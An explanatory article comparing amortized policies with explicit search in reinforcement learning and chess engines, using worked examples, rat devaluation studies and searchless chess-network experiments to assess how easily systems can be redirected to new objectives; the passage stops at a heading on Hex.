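# Amortized policies, explicit search, and whether AI systems can be redirected to new goals

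## What are amortized policies, explicit search and retargeting?

An amortized policy is a rule or network that maps a situation to an action in one pass, because the computation needed to find good actions was done during training. In explicit search, a program does this computation at run time. It generates several options, predicts the result of each, scores the results against an objective and takes the best. A system that chooses its actions this way is a planner. Retargeting means giving a system a new objective while keeping its skill. The objective is the standard used to score the system's choices, such as a reward or cost function, a written instruction or a test.

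A chess program that searches thousands of continuations before it moves is a planner, while a network that takes in a board position and outputs a move is an amortized policy. Both may play well, but they differ in how easily they can be given a new goal, such as losing the game instead of winning it. The planner can search the same continuations and reverse their scores. The network has no input for the new objective, and researchers have to test how much of its skill they can keep.

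### States, actions and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behavior through rewards. A state is the situation at one moment, such as a board position or the angles of a robot's joints. An action is a move available in that state, and a reward is a number that scores what happens. A policy, usually written π, gives an action for every state, or a probability for each action. A world model predicts which state follows from an action. In chess, the rules serve as a perfect world model, but a robot usually relies on an approximate one learned from data.

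A value function estimates how much reward is still to come. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Value of a Policy*, defines two versions. V^π(s) is the expected reward from following policy π from state s onward. Q^π(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a in state s and following π after that. The two fit together:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ V^π(s′) ]

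Here s′ is the next state, R is the immediate reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The superscript π shows that a value holds only for one way of acting afterwards, and it also holds only for one reward function. For example, a winning chess position has a high value for a player who goes on to win from it and a much lower value for a beginner.

Many systems that learn values aim for the best possible policy. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* gives the equation for this case, in which the term for the future is the highest value over all the next actions. Every stored value therefore depends on the assumption that the system will keep maximizing the same reward. The paper also distinguishes model-free methods, which learn a policy directly from experience, from model-based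 methods, which plan with a world model. Model-free methods need a lot of experience and have to relearn the policy when the environment starts to behave differently.

### Where the word "amortized" comes from

Amortization means spreading out a cost. In this field, it means spreading out the computation that inference takes, as *Predictive Coding, Variational Autoencoders, and Biological Connections* (2020) explains. This usage began among researchers on variational inference, as Amos recounts in *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022).

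Variational inference estimates how probable each possible hidden cause of an observation is. The exact probabilities usually take too long to compute, so a statistician picks a simple family of distributions with adjustable parameters λ and tunes λ to bring the distribution as close as possible to the true one. The classical form tunes λ separately for each observation. The amortized form, as *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) describes it, replaces this tuning with one shared function, a network with weights φ that takes an observation x and returns λ = f_φ(x). Training the network takes a lot of computation, but each new observation then needs only one pass through it. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) described the same tradeoff, in which computation upfront allows rapid answers to a wide range of queries.

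Amos measured the speedup on a variational autoencoder, the best-known model of this type, using images of handwritten digits. Solving a batch of 1,024 inference problems from scratch took 8 seconds, while the trained network produced answers of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. Over millions of training steps, this cuts the time from a month to a few hours.

Amortized methods are faster but often less accurate. They generally find worse parameters than case-by-case tuning does, according to *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021). *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piché and colleagues, 2020) describes the same weakness in reinforcement learning policy networks, which it treats as a form of amortized optimization. Letting the network refine its answer over several rounds improved performance on standard control tasks.

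People also seem to amortize. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, asked 146 volunteers to guess which officers in a military hierarchy would defect to an enemy offering bribes. When a simple question came before a harder one that contained it, a person's answer to the simple question helped predict their answer to the harder one, with a modest correlation of 0.28. The correlation disappeared when the harder question came first. In a further experiment, reuse also made people faster. Reusing an earlier answer saved them effort but also carried over any errors in it.

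Amos's tutorial distinguishes models by their access to the objective, which is its most useful definition for retargeting. A fully amortized model maps a situation to a solution without accessing the objective after training. A semi-amortized model does access it, typically over several rounds. For example, it might start from a learned guess and then take a few gradient steps, which are small corrections that lower the cost. If an engineer changes the cost function, the fully amortized model returns the same solution as before. The semi-amortized model still starts from the old guess, but it uses the new cost function to correct it.

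### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge, a researcher in machine learning and neuroscience, extended this distinction from inference to action. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) classified reinforcement learning algorithms by whether they produce a policy or a plan (a whole sequence of actions), and by whether they optimize afresh for each state or learn one function for all states. It classified standard model-free methods as amortized policies. Planning algorithms optimize a new plan for each state, and some methods from control theory optimize a new policy for each state. The paper placed no algorithms in the remaining category, amortized plans.

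Millidge later restated the idea in a blog post as a contrast between direct and amortized optimization, and argued that the two differ in their safety properties. Direct optimization computes a response to each new situation on the spot:

g(x) = argmin_y L(y; x), with y ranging over the available options A

Here g(x) is the system's output in situation x, and L(y; x) says how bad option y would be there. "Argmin" picks out the option with the lowest L. Amortized optimization evaluates a function that training has already fixed:

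g(x) = f_φ*(x), where φ* = argmin_φ E[ ℓ(y, f_φ(x)) ], averaged over pairs (x, y) from a dataset D

D holds situations paired with good answers, and ℓ measures how far the network's output is from the good answer. This method also involves a minimization, but it ends before the new x arrives, and it minimizes the mismatch with the examples rather than L. The objective L, which made those answers good, affects the amortized formula only through D. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the answers, and training instead adjusts φ to raise the average reward. The reward is still no longer part of the computation once training stops.

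According to *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of Millidge's post, with unlimited computing power a direct optimizer converges on the best option for its objective, while an amortized one converges on the best description of its training data. A direct optimizer can also depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before. An amortized system's behavior in an unfamiliar situation depends on how its network generalizes.

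The summary treats amortized policies and explicit search as ends of a spectrum, and most planners that work well on hard problems fall somewhere between them. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, searches through possible moves, but a network supplies a policy prior, a first guess at which moves are worth considering. A learned value function estimates how good a position is, so that the search can drop unpromising branches early. The results of a search can also become training data for the network. Training a network to reproduce the outputs of a slower process is called distillation, and in this case it turns explicit search into an amortized policy.

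Some readers of the summary doubted that the distinction is as clean as the formulas suggest. One pointed out that a language model set to give its single most likely continuation also takes an argmax. It does, but over scores that the network itself produces for the next word, so there is no separate objective to replace. A stronger objection from the same comments was that a network could learn a search algorithm from data. The amortized formula, f_φ(x), doesn't rule this out, because it describes only how a system was made and what its inputs and outputs are. Determining whether something like a search happens inside takes a different kind of evidence.

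### A two-step example

A small decision problem shows what goes wrong when the objective changes. A system first chooses between actions a and b. Action a leads to a choice between outcomes worth 10 and 0, and action b leads to a choice between outcomes worth 4 and 3.

The original objective is to maximize the outcome. After a, the system will take the 10, so a is worth 10. After b, it will take the 4, so b is worth 4. Training stores these values and a policy that plays a and then takes the 10.

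Now the objective becomes "minimize". The best reachable outcome is 0. Three systems that behaved identically before the change now come apart.

| System | Basis for the first move | First move | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored policy | repeats the trained move | a | 10 |
| Stored values, lowest wins | compares 10 with 4 | b | 3 |
| Planner that searches again | compares 0 with 3 | a | 0 |

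The stored policy reaches the worst possible outcome. The planner does well because its world model doesn't include the objective. Action a still leads to the choice between 10 and 0, so a new search under "minimize" finds the 0.

In the middle row, reversing the goal by picking the lowest stored value beats doing nothing but misses the 0. The stored value of a is 10 only because the system was going to choose the 10. A value function depends on how the system is expected to act afterwards, so reversing its sign gives the right first move for a minimizer whose second move will be made by a maximizer, not for one that makes both moves. If a maximizer moves second, b is the better choice, since it leads to 4 and a leads to 10.

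The reversed values are accurate at the last step because nothing follows it, so the system in the middle row correctly takes the 3 over the 4. It could also correct its first move by recomputing its values. It would now take the 0 after a and the 3 after b, so the new values of a and b would be 0 and 3, and it would choose a. But recomputing the values is a round of planning or retraining, and a longer problem may need many such rounds.

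The same problem affects a more flexible design, which stores where the policy leads separately from what each place is worth so that a new reward can be added without relearning the rest. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives an example in a maze. The simulated agent first learns routes to one reward. A larger reward then appears elsewhere, and the agent learns of it by starting at that spot. Its predictions from the old starting points still follow the old routes, so the new reward doesn't change the value it assigns to those points. In the two-step problem, such a system would have stored "a ends at the 10, b ends at the 4", and it would pick b.

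### Retargetability as a matter of degree

A system is more retargetable the more skill it keeps under the new objective and the less computation, data and human work the change requires. The natural comparison for skill is a system built for the new objective from the start. On a scale where 10 is complete failure and 0 is perfect, the stored policy in the example keeps none of its skill, the planner keeps all of it, and the reversed values recover seven tenths. That last figure depends on the numbers chosen for the example. With 9 and 8 in place of 4 and 3, the same method would still choose b but end at 8.

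The work needed to retarget a system depends mainly on whether its weights have to change. Run-time retargeting changes an input or a scoring function and involves no further training. It works for a planner whose search can score options with a new function. It also works when a verifier, a program or model outside the proposer, checks or scores the proposer's solutions, because an engineer can replace the verifier without changing the proposer. An amortized policy can be retargeted at run time without explicit search if it is goal-conditioned, meaning that it takes a description of the goal as an input. A new description redirects it immediately, as long as training has prepared it for goals of that kind. Retargeting by retraining updates the network's weights, which can take anything from a brief adjustment to a repeat of the whole training run.

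Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a formal definition, which they need for a theorem about power-seeking. They consider a function f that takes a set of outcomes and a parameter θ, such as a utility function, and returns the probability that the system brings about one of those outcomes. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. Then f is retargetable from A to B if there is a single permutation σ, a fixed way of shuffling the entries of θ, such that for every θ:

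if f(B | θ) < f(A | θ), then f(A | σ·θ) < f(B | σ·θ)

Under this definition, whenever the system prefers A, the same shuffle of its parameter makes it prefer B. The paper's example is the video game Pac-Man, where A contains one outcome, death by a nearby ghost, and B contains two, eating a cherry and eating an apple. If the utility function gives death 10 and the fruits 5 and 0, a system that maximizes utility heads for the ghost. If the utility of death is swapped with that of a fruit, the system heads for that fruit instead. A stronger version of the definition requires n different shuffles that all move the choice to B and never produce the same parameter twice.

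Their counterexample is a function they call "stubborn", which chooses A whatever θ is, so shuffling θ never changes its choice.

The definition is looser than the everyday idea of redirecting a skilled system, because it doesn't consider skill or how hard the change is. A program that picks among the three Pac-Man outcomes at random satisfies it trivially, because it never favors A and so the condition never applies. Turner and Tadepalli also treat retargetability as a property of the training process, which takes in a reward function and outputs a policy. A different reward function would have produced a different policy, but once training is over, the policy may be as hard to redirect as the counterexample. For example, the stored policy in the two-step problem plays a under both "maximize" and "minimize", although the process that trained it would have followed either instruction.

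### Outcome devaluation in rats

Psychologists had a laboratory test for this property long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, and then paired the pellets with illness so that the rats came to dislike them. Experimenters usually induce the illness with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, according to *Investigating habits*. Adams and Dickinson then returned the rats to the lever to see whether they would still press it.

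No pellets arrive during the test. If they did, a rat could press, receive a pellet, find it disgusting and learn that pressing is no longer worthwhile, which would be retraining. Withholding pellets therefore tests whether the pellet's new value affects the old behavior without further practice.

After moderate training, rats press the lever much less once the pellet has lost its value, but after extensive training with one lever and one reward, they keep pressing. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with discovering this and cites a long series of replications.

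In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan explained the pattern by proposing that the brain has two systems. One searches a tree of consequences (press the lever, food drops, go to the food tray, eat), and the other stores a value for each action in each situation. This task requires four stored values. At the start, pressing is worth 1 and going to the tray is worth 0, and once food has dropped the two are reversed. None of these values refers to pellets, so they don't change when the pellets are made disgusting. A search through the tree reaches the pellet itself and so takes its new, lower value into account.

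Lesion studies support the idea of two systems. Damage to the dopamine supply of the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, lets rats stay sensitive to devaluation even after heavy training. Damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex makes rats insensitive to it after only moderate training.

Daw and colleagues proposed that the system with the less uncertain estimate takes control. Search makes better use of limited experience, so it takes control early. But each step it looks ahead adds a little error, while a cache adds almost none, so the cache can take over once experience is plentiful. The proposal fits two exceptions to this shift. Rats that learn two actions for two different rewards stay sensitive to changes in a reward's value even after extensive training, and in the model their experience is spread more thinly. Going to the food tray, which is one step from the reward,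 also tends to stay sensitive when lever pressing does not, though Daw and colleagues call this evidence less persuasive.

Dickinson put less weight on the amount of practice. He thought an overtrained rat presses so steadily that it no longer experiences a connection between pressing more and getting more. He reported that even limited training produced insensitive behavior when the schedule kept that connection weak.

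Newer results from this test are more mixed than the classic one. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* found the expected sensitivity in mice with limited training. But rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* still responded less for alcohol after free access to it, even after at least 100 training sessions. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failures to induce habits experimentally in people. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, also argue that if the procedure doesn't lower the outcome's value enough, goal-directed behavior looks like habit, because the subject keeps responding for a reward it still wants.

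## How well can a network play chess without searching?

Researchers can measure how much skill a cache of stored values, like the one in Daw and colleagues' model, can hold by switching off a chess program's search and counting how many games it still wins. The best chess networks play at master strength without searching, but they play far better with search.

Elo ratings measure this difference. The gap between two players' ratings predicts what share of the game points each will win. A player rated 100 Elo higher should win about 64% of them, and a player rated 400 Elo higher about 91%.

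### How AlphaZero turns search into a network

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its network takes in a position and produces a policy prior over the possible moves and a value, which estimates the result of the game. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program runs a Monte Carlo tree search from the current position. It follows hundreds of possible lines of play, mostly along moves that the prior favors or that have led to good positions so far, and the network evaluates the position at the end of each line.
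2. The program counts how often the search tried each first move, and uses these counts to choose the move it plays. Moves that hold up under search collect more visits.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its policy comes closer to the visit counts and its value comes closer to the actual result of the game.
4. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

For example, suppose the network gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the sacrifice wins and devotes 300 of its 400 visits to it. Training then pushes the network's probability for that move toward 75%. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) calls this kind of search a policy improvement operator, meaning that it takes in one policy and returns a better one. Distillation then stores the better policy in the network.

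Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, built a loop of this kind for the board game Hex and measured both halves of it. They trained a network to minimize

L = −Σ_a [n(s, a) / n(s)] log π(a | s)

where n(s, a) is the number of times the search tried move a in position s, and n(s) is the total number of tries, 10,000 in their experiments. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the shares of visits. The finished network roughly matched the search it had imitated, winning 87 of 162 games against it. They then used the network to guide a new search, which beat the original search in 97% of games. Doubling the original's number of simulations produced a win rate of only 56%.

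A good network also lets a search examine fewer positions. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with about 70 million for the conventional engine Stockfish.

### Distilling Stockfish into a transformer

AlphaZero's designers built its network to work with a search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without one. They trained it by distilling Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine. Stockfish stayed fixed and was distilled once, whereas AlphaZero's network learns repeatedly from a search that improves as the network does.

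The published dataset, ChessBench, contains about 530 million distinct positions from 10 million human games on the chess website Lichess. Stockfish evaluated each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15.3 billion action values and would have taken a single processor more than 24 years.

Stockfish scores a move in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A standard formula turns a score c into a chance of winning:

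win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 c))

An advantage of one pawn (c = 100) converts to about a 59% chance of winning. Ruoss and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the bin for a given position and move. Their largest model had 270 million parameters.

To choose a move, a program lists the legal ones, the network predicts a value for each, and the program plays the move with the highest prediction:

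â(s) = argmax_a Q̂(s, a)

Nothing in this procedure works out the position after a move or the opponent's reply. It is the stored-values design from the two-step example.

The largest network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in blitz games against humans, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. Against other computer programs on the site, its rating was 2299. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, with a puzzle counted as solved only if the network got every move right.

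Ruoss and colleagues also tried a more direct amortized policy, which outputs a move without estimating any values. In a comparison of small networks trained on equal numbers of examples, it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the versions that predicted values. Their main explanation is that a best-move label omits how good the other moves were. The Hex experiment is consistent with this, since a network trained on the search's full visit counts was about 50 Elo points stronger than one trained only on the search's chosen move.

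### What search still adds

The same study ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero. Each played with a search of 400 simulations per move, with its value network alone, and with its policy network alone.

| System | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
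| 270-million-parameter transformer | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move | – | – | 2711 |

The most informative comparisons are within a row, because the network stays the same and only the search changes. Search adds 440 Elo points to Leela's value network and 478 to AlphaZero's. By the usual Elo formula, Leela with search would score about 93% against its own value network. The value-only players already get a little help from looking one move ahead, since they evaluate the position after each legal move. Compared with the policy networks, which choose a move in a single pass, search adds 566 points for Leela and 693 for AlphaZero.

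Comparisons between rows are less reliable because Leela and AlphaZero receive the history of the game, while the transformer receives little more than the current board. The transformer finished 412 points below the Stockfish setting that produced its labels, and Ruoss and colleagues concluded that perfect distillation was not yet achievable.

Puzzle scores make the gap look smaller. The transformer solved 95.4% of puzzles and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%, although AlphaZero was 171 points stronger in the tournament. A puzzle always has a winning answer, but a game also requires dozens of sound moves in quieter positions, and one blunder can lose it. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) found in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that extra training on puzzles made a strong network better at puzzles but much worse at whole games.

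### Memorization and depth

The test positions overlap too little with the training data for recall to explain how well the network plays. In a fresh set of test games, 14.7% of positions also appeared in the training data, mostly from the first few moves, where players repeat popular openings. The network solved 95% of the puzzles, although only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

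Memorized openings don't explain the result either. Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicate positions, so each common opening appeared only a few times in training. When they restored the natural frequencies of positions in a smaller experiment, puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. The network must therefore have learned something that carries over to new positions. This has limits, since a small version played much worse when the pieces started on shuffled squares.

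It is harder to establish what the network learned. A transformer processes its input through a series of layers, each of which could in principle carry out one step of a longer calculation, such as looking one move further ahead. Ruoss and colleagues tested whether depth matters by varying the number of layers while keeping the parameter count roughly constant. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32.

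Deep networks clearly did better than shallow ones, which is consistent with the task needing several steps of computation in sequence. But those steps need not be a search, because recognizing a complicated pattern can also take many layers. The gains also stopped at around 16 layers. Studies of the inside of Leela's networks provide more direct evidence, since they found signs that the networks had learned to look ahead to future moves, according to a summary by Miłosz and colleagues.

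### Why the network didn't hurry to checkmate

In some completely won positions, the transformer failed to finish the game. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves instead of a centipawn score, and Ruoss and colleagues converted every such report to a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in 3 and a mate in 5 got the same label.

In one game against a human rated 2145, the paper's smallest network could have forced mate in 3 with a knight check, but it played a different knight check that forced mate in 5. Both moves win for certain, so this was not a mistake by the standard the network was trained on. But the network has no record of its earlier moves, so it may start one winning plan and switch to another on the next turn. If it keeps switching for long enough, the game can end in a draw or even a loss.

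The labels rewarded being in a winning position, but not winning quickly. If their values had shrunk slightly with every extra move, as future rewards do under the discount factor γ, the mate in 3 would have scored higher than slower wins. An engineer could add that preference to a planner's scoring function, but this network would have needed new labels and another training run.

Ruoss and colleagues fixed the problem by using Stockfish, a chess engine that searches, to help their otherwise searchless bot finish won games. When the network's five best moves all had predicted values above 99%, the bot checked them with Stockfish. If Stockfish's evaluations agreed, the bot played the move that Stockfish rated highest among the five.

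### Is it grandmaster level?

Ruoss and colleagues called a Lichess rating of 2895 grandmaster level. Arjun Panickssery objected in *Skepticism about DeepMind's grandmaster level chess*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500 from FIDE, the international chess federation. Panickssery guessed that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points higher than FIDE ratings for the same skill, though the conversion is less clear at the top. People on Lichess also have to find a bot and challenge it, rather than being paired with it automatically, so the bot's opponents may not be typical players.

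One of the paper's authors replied that the bot had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against people. Panickssery accepted this and updated the post. Another commenter, a regular Lichess player, wrote that most grandmasters have blitz ratings of about 2600 to 2800 there, which would make 2895 a grandmaster-level rating.

Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the 596-point gap between the network's ratings against humans and against bots. First, humans often resign lost positions, while bots play on and give the network more chances to go wrong. Second, humans and bots rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Third, the network makes occasional tactical mistakes that bots punish more severely than humans do. The chess masters who reviewed its games for the paper found support for the third reason, since a single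 blunder could explain most of its losses to bots.

More thinking time helps a human calculate, but it doesn't help a network that always makes the same single evaluation of each move. A commenter on Panickssery's post therefore asked for games against strong players at tournament speed. Miłosz and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody had tested any of these searchless networks under such conditions, and they prefer the word "master". The results support a claim of grandmaster strength only in online blitz against people.

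### Chessformer

Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) reported that the project's newest networks solved more hard puzzles without search than DeepMind's 270-million-parameter transformer. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, then described Chessformer, a design that reached a rating of 2347 in a single pass.

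*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents the current version. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and adjusts how strongly squares influence one another according to the position. Opposite corners, for example, are far apart, but a bishop can travel between them in one move. The network learned from stored games that an earlier Leela network played against itself using search, so it too distills a search. Early experiments suggested that the strength of the searching teacher matters far more than the type of network inside it.

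With 191 million parameters, Chessformer earned a rating of 2374 from a single pass and 2466 when it evaluated the result of every legal move. Monroe and colleagues fixed the DeepMind transformer's rating at 2299, the same as in the earlier tournament. The single-pass player used about 2% as much computation per move as the DeepMind transformer. The 2466 rating is close to the 2470 that AlphaZero earned with search in the earlier tournament, though the two tournaments had different entrants.

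Better networks have not made search unnecessary. In the full Leela engine, replacing an older network of similar size with Chessformer added more than 100 Elo points. Versions of Leela that used Chessformer beat Stockfish in the final of one major computer tournament and finished ahead of it in two others.

Networks that play without search are still weakest at long combinations. Miłosz and colleagues tested the released Chessformer network on positions with a forced checkmate, and counted a position as solved only if every move the network chose kept the forced mate available. It solved 99.9% of the mates in one, 92.6% of the mates in three and 58.0% of the mates in five.

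A network playing without search can occasionally miss even a mate in one. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a position in which a Leela network gave a probability of 28.8% to a queen move that was checkmate and 35.8% to a pawn capture. They traced the error to features inside the network that gave too much weight to defense. A search one move deep would have found the checkmate, because checkmate ends the game and the resulting position needs no estimate.

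## What happens when a searchless chess network gets a new objective?

An ordinary searchless chess network has no input for a new goal, but researchers can test how well the moves it learned for standard chess work in a game with a different winning condition. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) reports the fullest such test. In the variant with a new goal, the paper's network made a legal move about 96% of the time but won only 15% of its games.

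The network is a transformer with 270 million parameters, trained on the ChessBench positions with Stockfish's best move in each position as the label. It assigns a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves and plays the most probable one. It does not estimate values, and nothing stops it from choosing an illegal move.

Before training, Mészáros and colleagues removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same color. They could then test the network on such positions, which were unlike any it had seen.

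### Legal moves and good moves

| Test positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unusual sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights for White | 90.2% | 2.0% |

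The network clearly learned how the pieces move, since it rarely broke the rules even on boards with a dozen knights. In the 1,000 puzzles with unusual pieces, it made four illegal moves, all with pinned pieces, which may not move because they shield their own king. It handled the other 338 puzzles with a pin correctly.

Agreement with Stockfish is closer to a measure of skill, and it fell much further. It understates skill at the start of a game, when several moves are about equally good, and is fairer in puzzles, which usually have one right answer. But the network's opening moves also suggest habit. From the 959 shuffled starting positions, it pushed the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares 72% of the time, while Stockfish did so 28% of the time and spread its choices over many more moves.

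### Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros and colleagues then had the network play whole games of two variants. Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns and keeps the goal of checkmate. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing every white piece.

The network played 100 games against each of five weakened Stockfish engines, at skill levels 0 to 4 out of 20. It also played on Lichess, against people and programs.

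| | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in the tournament | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Place among six players | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Share of points won | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Share of Lichess players rated lower | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |

Lichess rates each variant separately, so the network's ratings are weak evidence that shuffling the pieces, as in Chess960, didn't hurt its play. Its opponents had an average rating of 1572 in standard chess, where it lost 35% of its games, and 2041 in Chess960, where it lost 63%. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also play Chess960 worse, because they can't use the openings they have memorized, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games.

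The tournament is the better comparison because the opponents stay the same. The network's score there fell from 61% to 36%, even though a full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides. The small network that Ruoss and colleagues tried on shuffled pieces was rated 1539 against other programs, compared with 2054 in standard chess. The goal is the same in both games, so these drops come from unfamiliar positions alone.

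In Horde, illegal moves become a practical problem. If errors were independent, a player with a 95.96% legal rate would attempt at least one illegal move in about four out of five games of 40 moves, compared with fewer than one in four at the Chess960 rate. Most of the network's moves in Horde were legal, but it still finished last.

### Was the new goal easier than the strange army?

Mészáros and colleagues point to a surprising result in Horde. The network did better as Black, with its usual pieces and a new goal, than as White, with 36 pawns and the usual goal. In the text, they report that it won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black.

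The second number appears to be a mistake. The paper's results table shows that opponents playing White beat the network in 205 of 250 games, and no Horde games were drawn, so the network won 45 games as Black. The 76 is its total wins for both colors, which matches the reported score of 15% over 500 games. The network therefore won 12% of its games as White and 18% as Black.

Black is also the easier side to play. When the engines in the tournament played one another, Black won 613 of 1,000 games. The weakest engine is a useful comparison because it and the network both faced the same four stronger engines:

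| Wins against the four stronger engines | As White (usual goal) | As Black (new goal) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 20 of 200 | 24 of 200 |
| Weakest engine | 11 of 200 | 54 of 200 |

The weakest engine did much better as Black than as White, while the network did barely any better. Compared with that engine, which searches, the network handled the strange army well and the new goal badly, which is the opposite of the surprising result. Illegal moves can't explain this, because the network made fewer of them as Black (2.8%) than as White (5.3%). The comparison involves only one engine and a few dozen wins, so it is weak evidence that the new goal was the harder change, but it is good evidence against the claim that the network adapted to that goal.

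### How much Horde can show about retargeting

Horde changes both the positions and the goal. When the network plays Black, it has its usual pieces, but White has a wall of pawns and no king, a setup the network never saw in training. Chess960 shows that the network plays worse in unfamiliar positions even when the goal stays the same, and no part of the experiment changes only the goal.

The new goal also rewards captures, which usually help in ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues write that the network, playing Black, learns that captures are advantageous. But its weights didn't change during these games, so it must have brought this preference from ordinary chess. A player who keeps capturing will win some games of Horde even without recognizing that the goal has changed. A goal that punished captures would be a much better test of whether the network can follow a new one.

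The network was also weak to begin with. Its blitz rating in standard chess was 1493, about 800 points below the DeepMind transformer's 2299 against other programs. Part of the weakness comes from repeating positions, since the network has no access to earlier moves, and 41% of its fast standard games on Lichess ended in draws. The results may not carry over to the strongest searchless networks.

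Ordinary Stockfish couldn't play Horde at all because it is designed to pursue checkmate, which isn't Black's objective in that game. Mészáros and colleagues had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a version with built-in support for chess variants. So the planner in this comparison could pursue the new goal only because programmers had already added support for Horde.

A later version of the study, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, is more cautious. It describes the network's grasp of the rules as robust but its strategic reasoning as "more limited".

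### Antichess and losing on purpose

A cleaner test would reverse who wins and keep the board, pieces and legal moves the same. Antichess comes close, since a player wins by losing every piece or running out of legal moves. But it also changes which moves are legal, because captures are compulsory and the king has no special status.

The alternative is chess with the ordinary rules, but each player tries to get checkmated. Both players need this goal because losing to an opponent who wants to win takes almost no skill, since a player can give away pieces and walk into mate. If the opponent also wants to lose, a player has to force them to deliver checkmate, which takes careful planning.

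A network with stored values can't reliably play this game by choosing the move with the lowest value. The two-step example showed that reversed values are wrong about a player's own later moves, and in chess they are also wrong about the opponent's moves. For two-player games, *Policy Gradient Search* optimizes each player's policy to maximize that player's own reward, so a move's value is based on an opponent who is trying to win.

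Let z(a, b) be a player's chance of winning ordinary chess after playing move a and receiving reply b. An ordinary opponent chooses the reply that makes z smallest, so the value of a is min_b z(a, b). The two rules for choosing a losing move are:

- lowest stored value: argmin_a min_b z(a, b)
- correct choice when both players want to lose: argmin_a max_b z(a, b)

Suppose a player who wants to lose has two possible moves. One offers the queen, and the player's chance of winning becomes 5% if the opponent takes it or 60% if the opponent declines. The other leads to a 20% or 30% chance, depending on the reply. The stored values are 5% and 20%, so the first rule selects the queen offer. An opponent who also wants to lose declines it, which leaves the player with a 60% chance of winning. The other move would have kept that chance to 30% at most.

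Stored values also lose detail in bad positions. The DeepMind transformer's training labels put every winning chance below about 0.8% into one bin. Under its conversion formula, a player reaches that bin when about 13 pawns behind, and from then on nearly every move has the same label. An antichess player may still have several pieces to get rid of at this point, and the values are no help in choosing how.

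The network of Mészáros and colleagues would do even worse under this rule, because it has no values to reverse. Its least probable move would usually be illegal, and training on best-move labels did not teach it to distinguish poor legal moves from terrible ones.

### Reversing the goal in Hex

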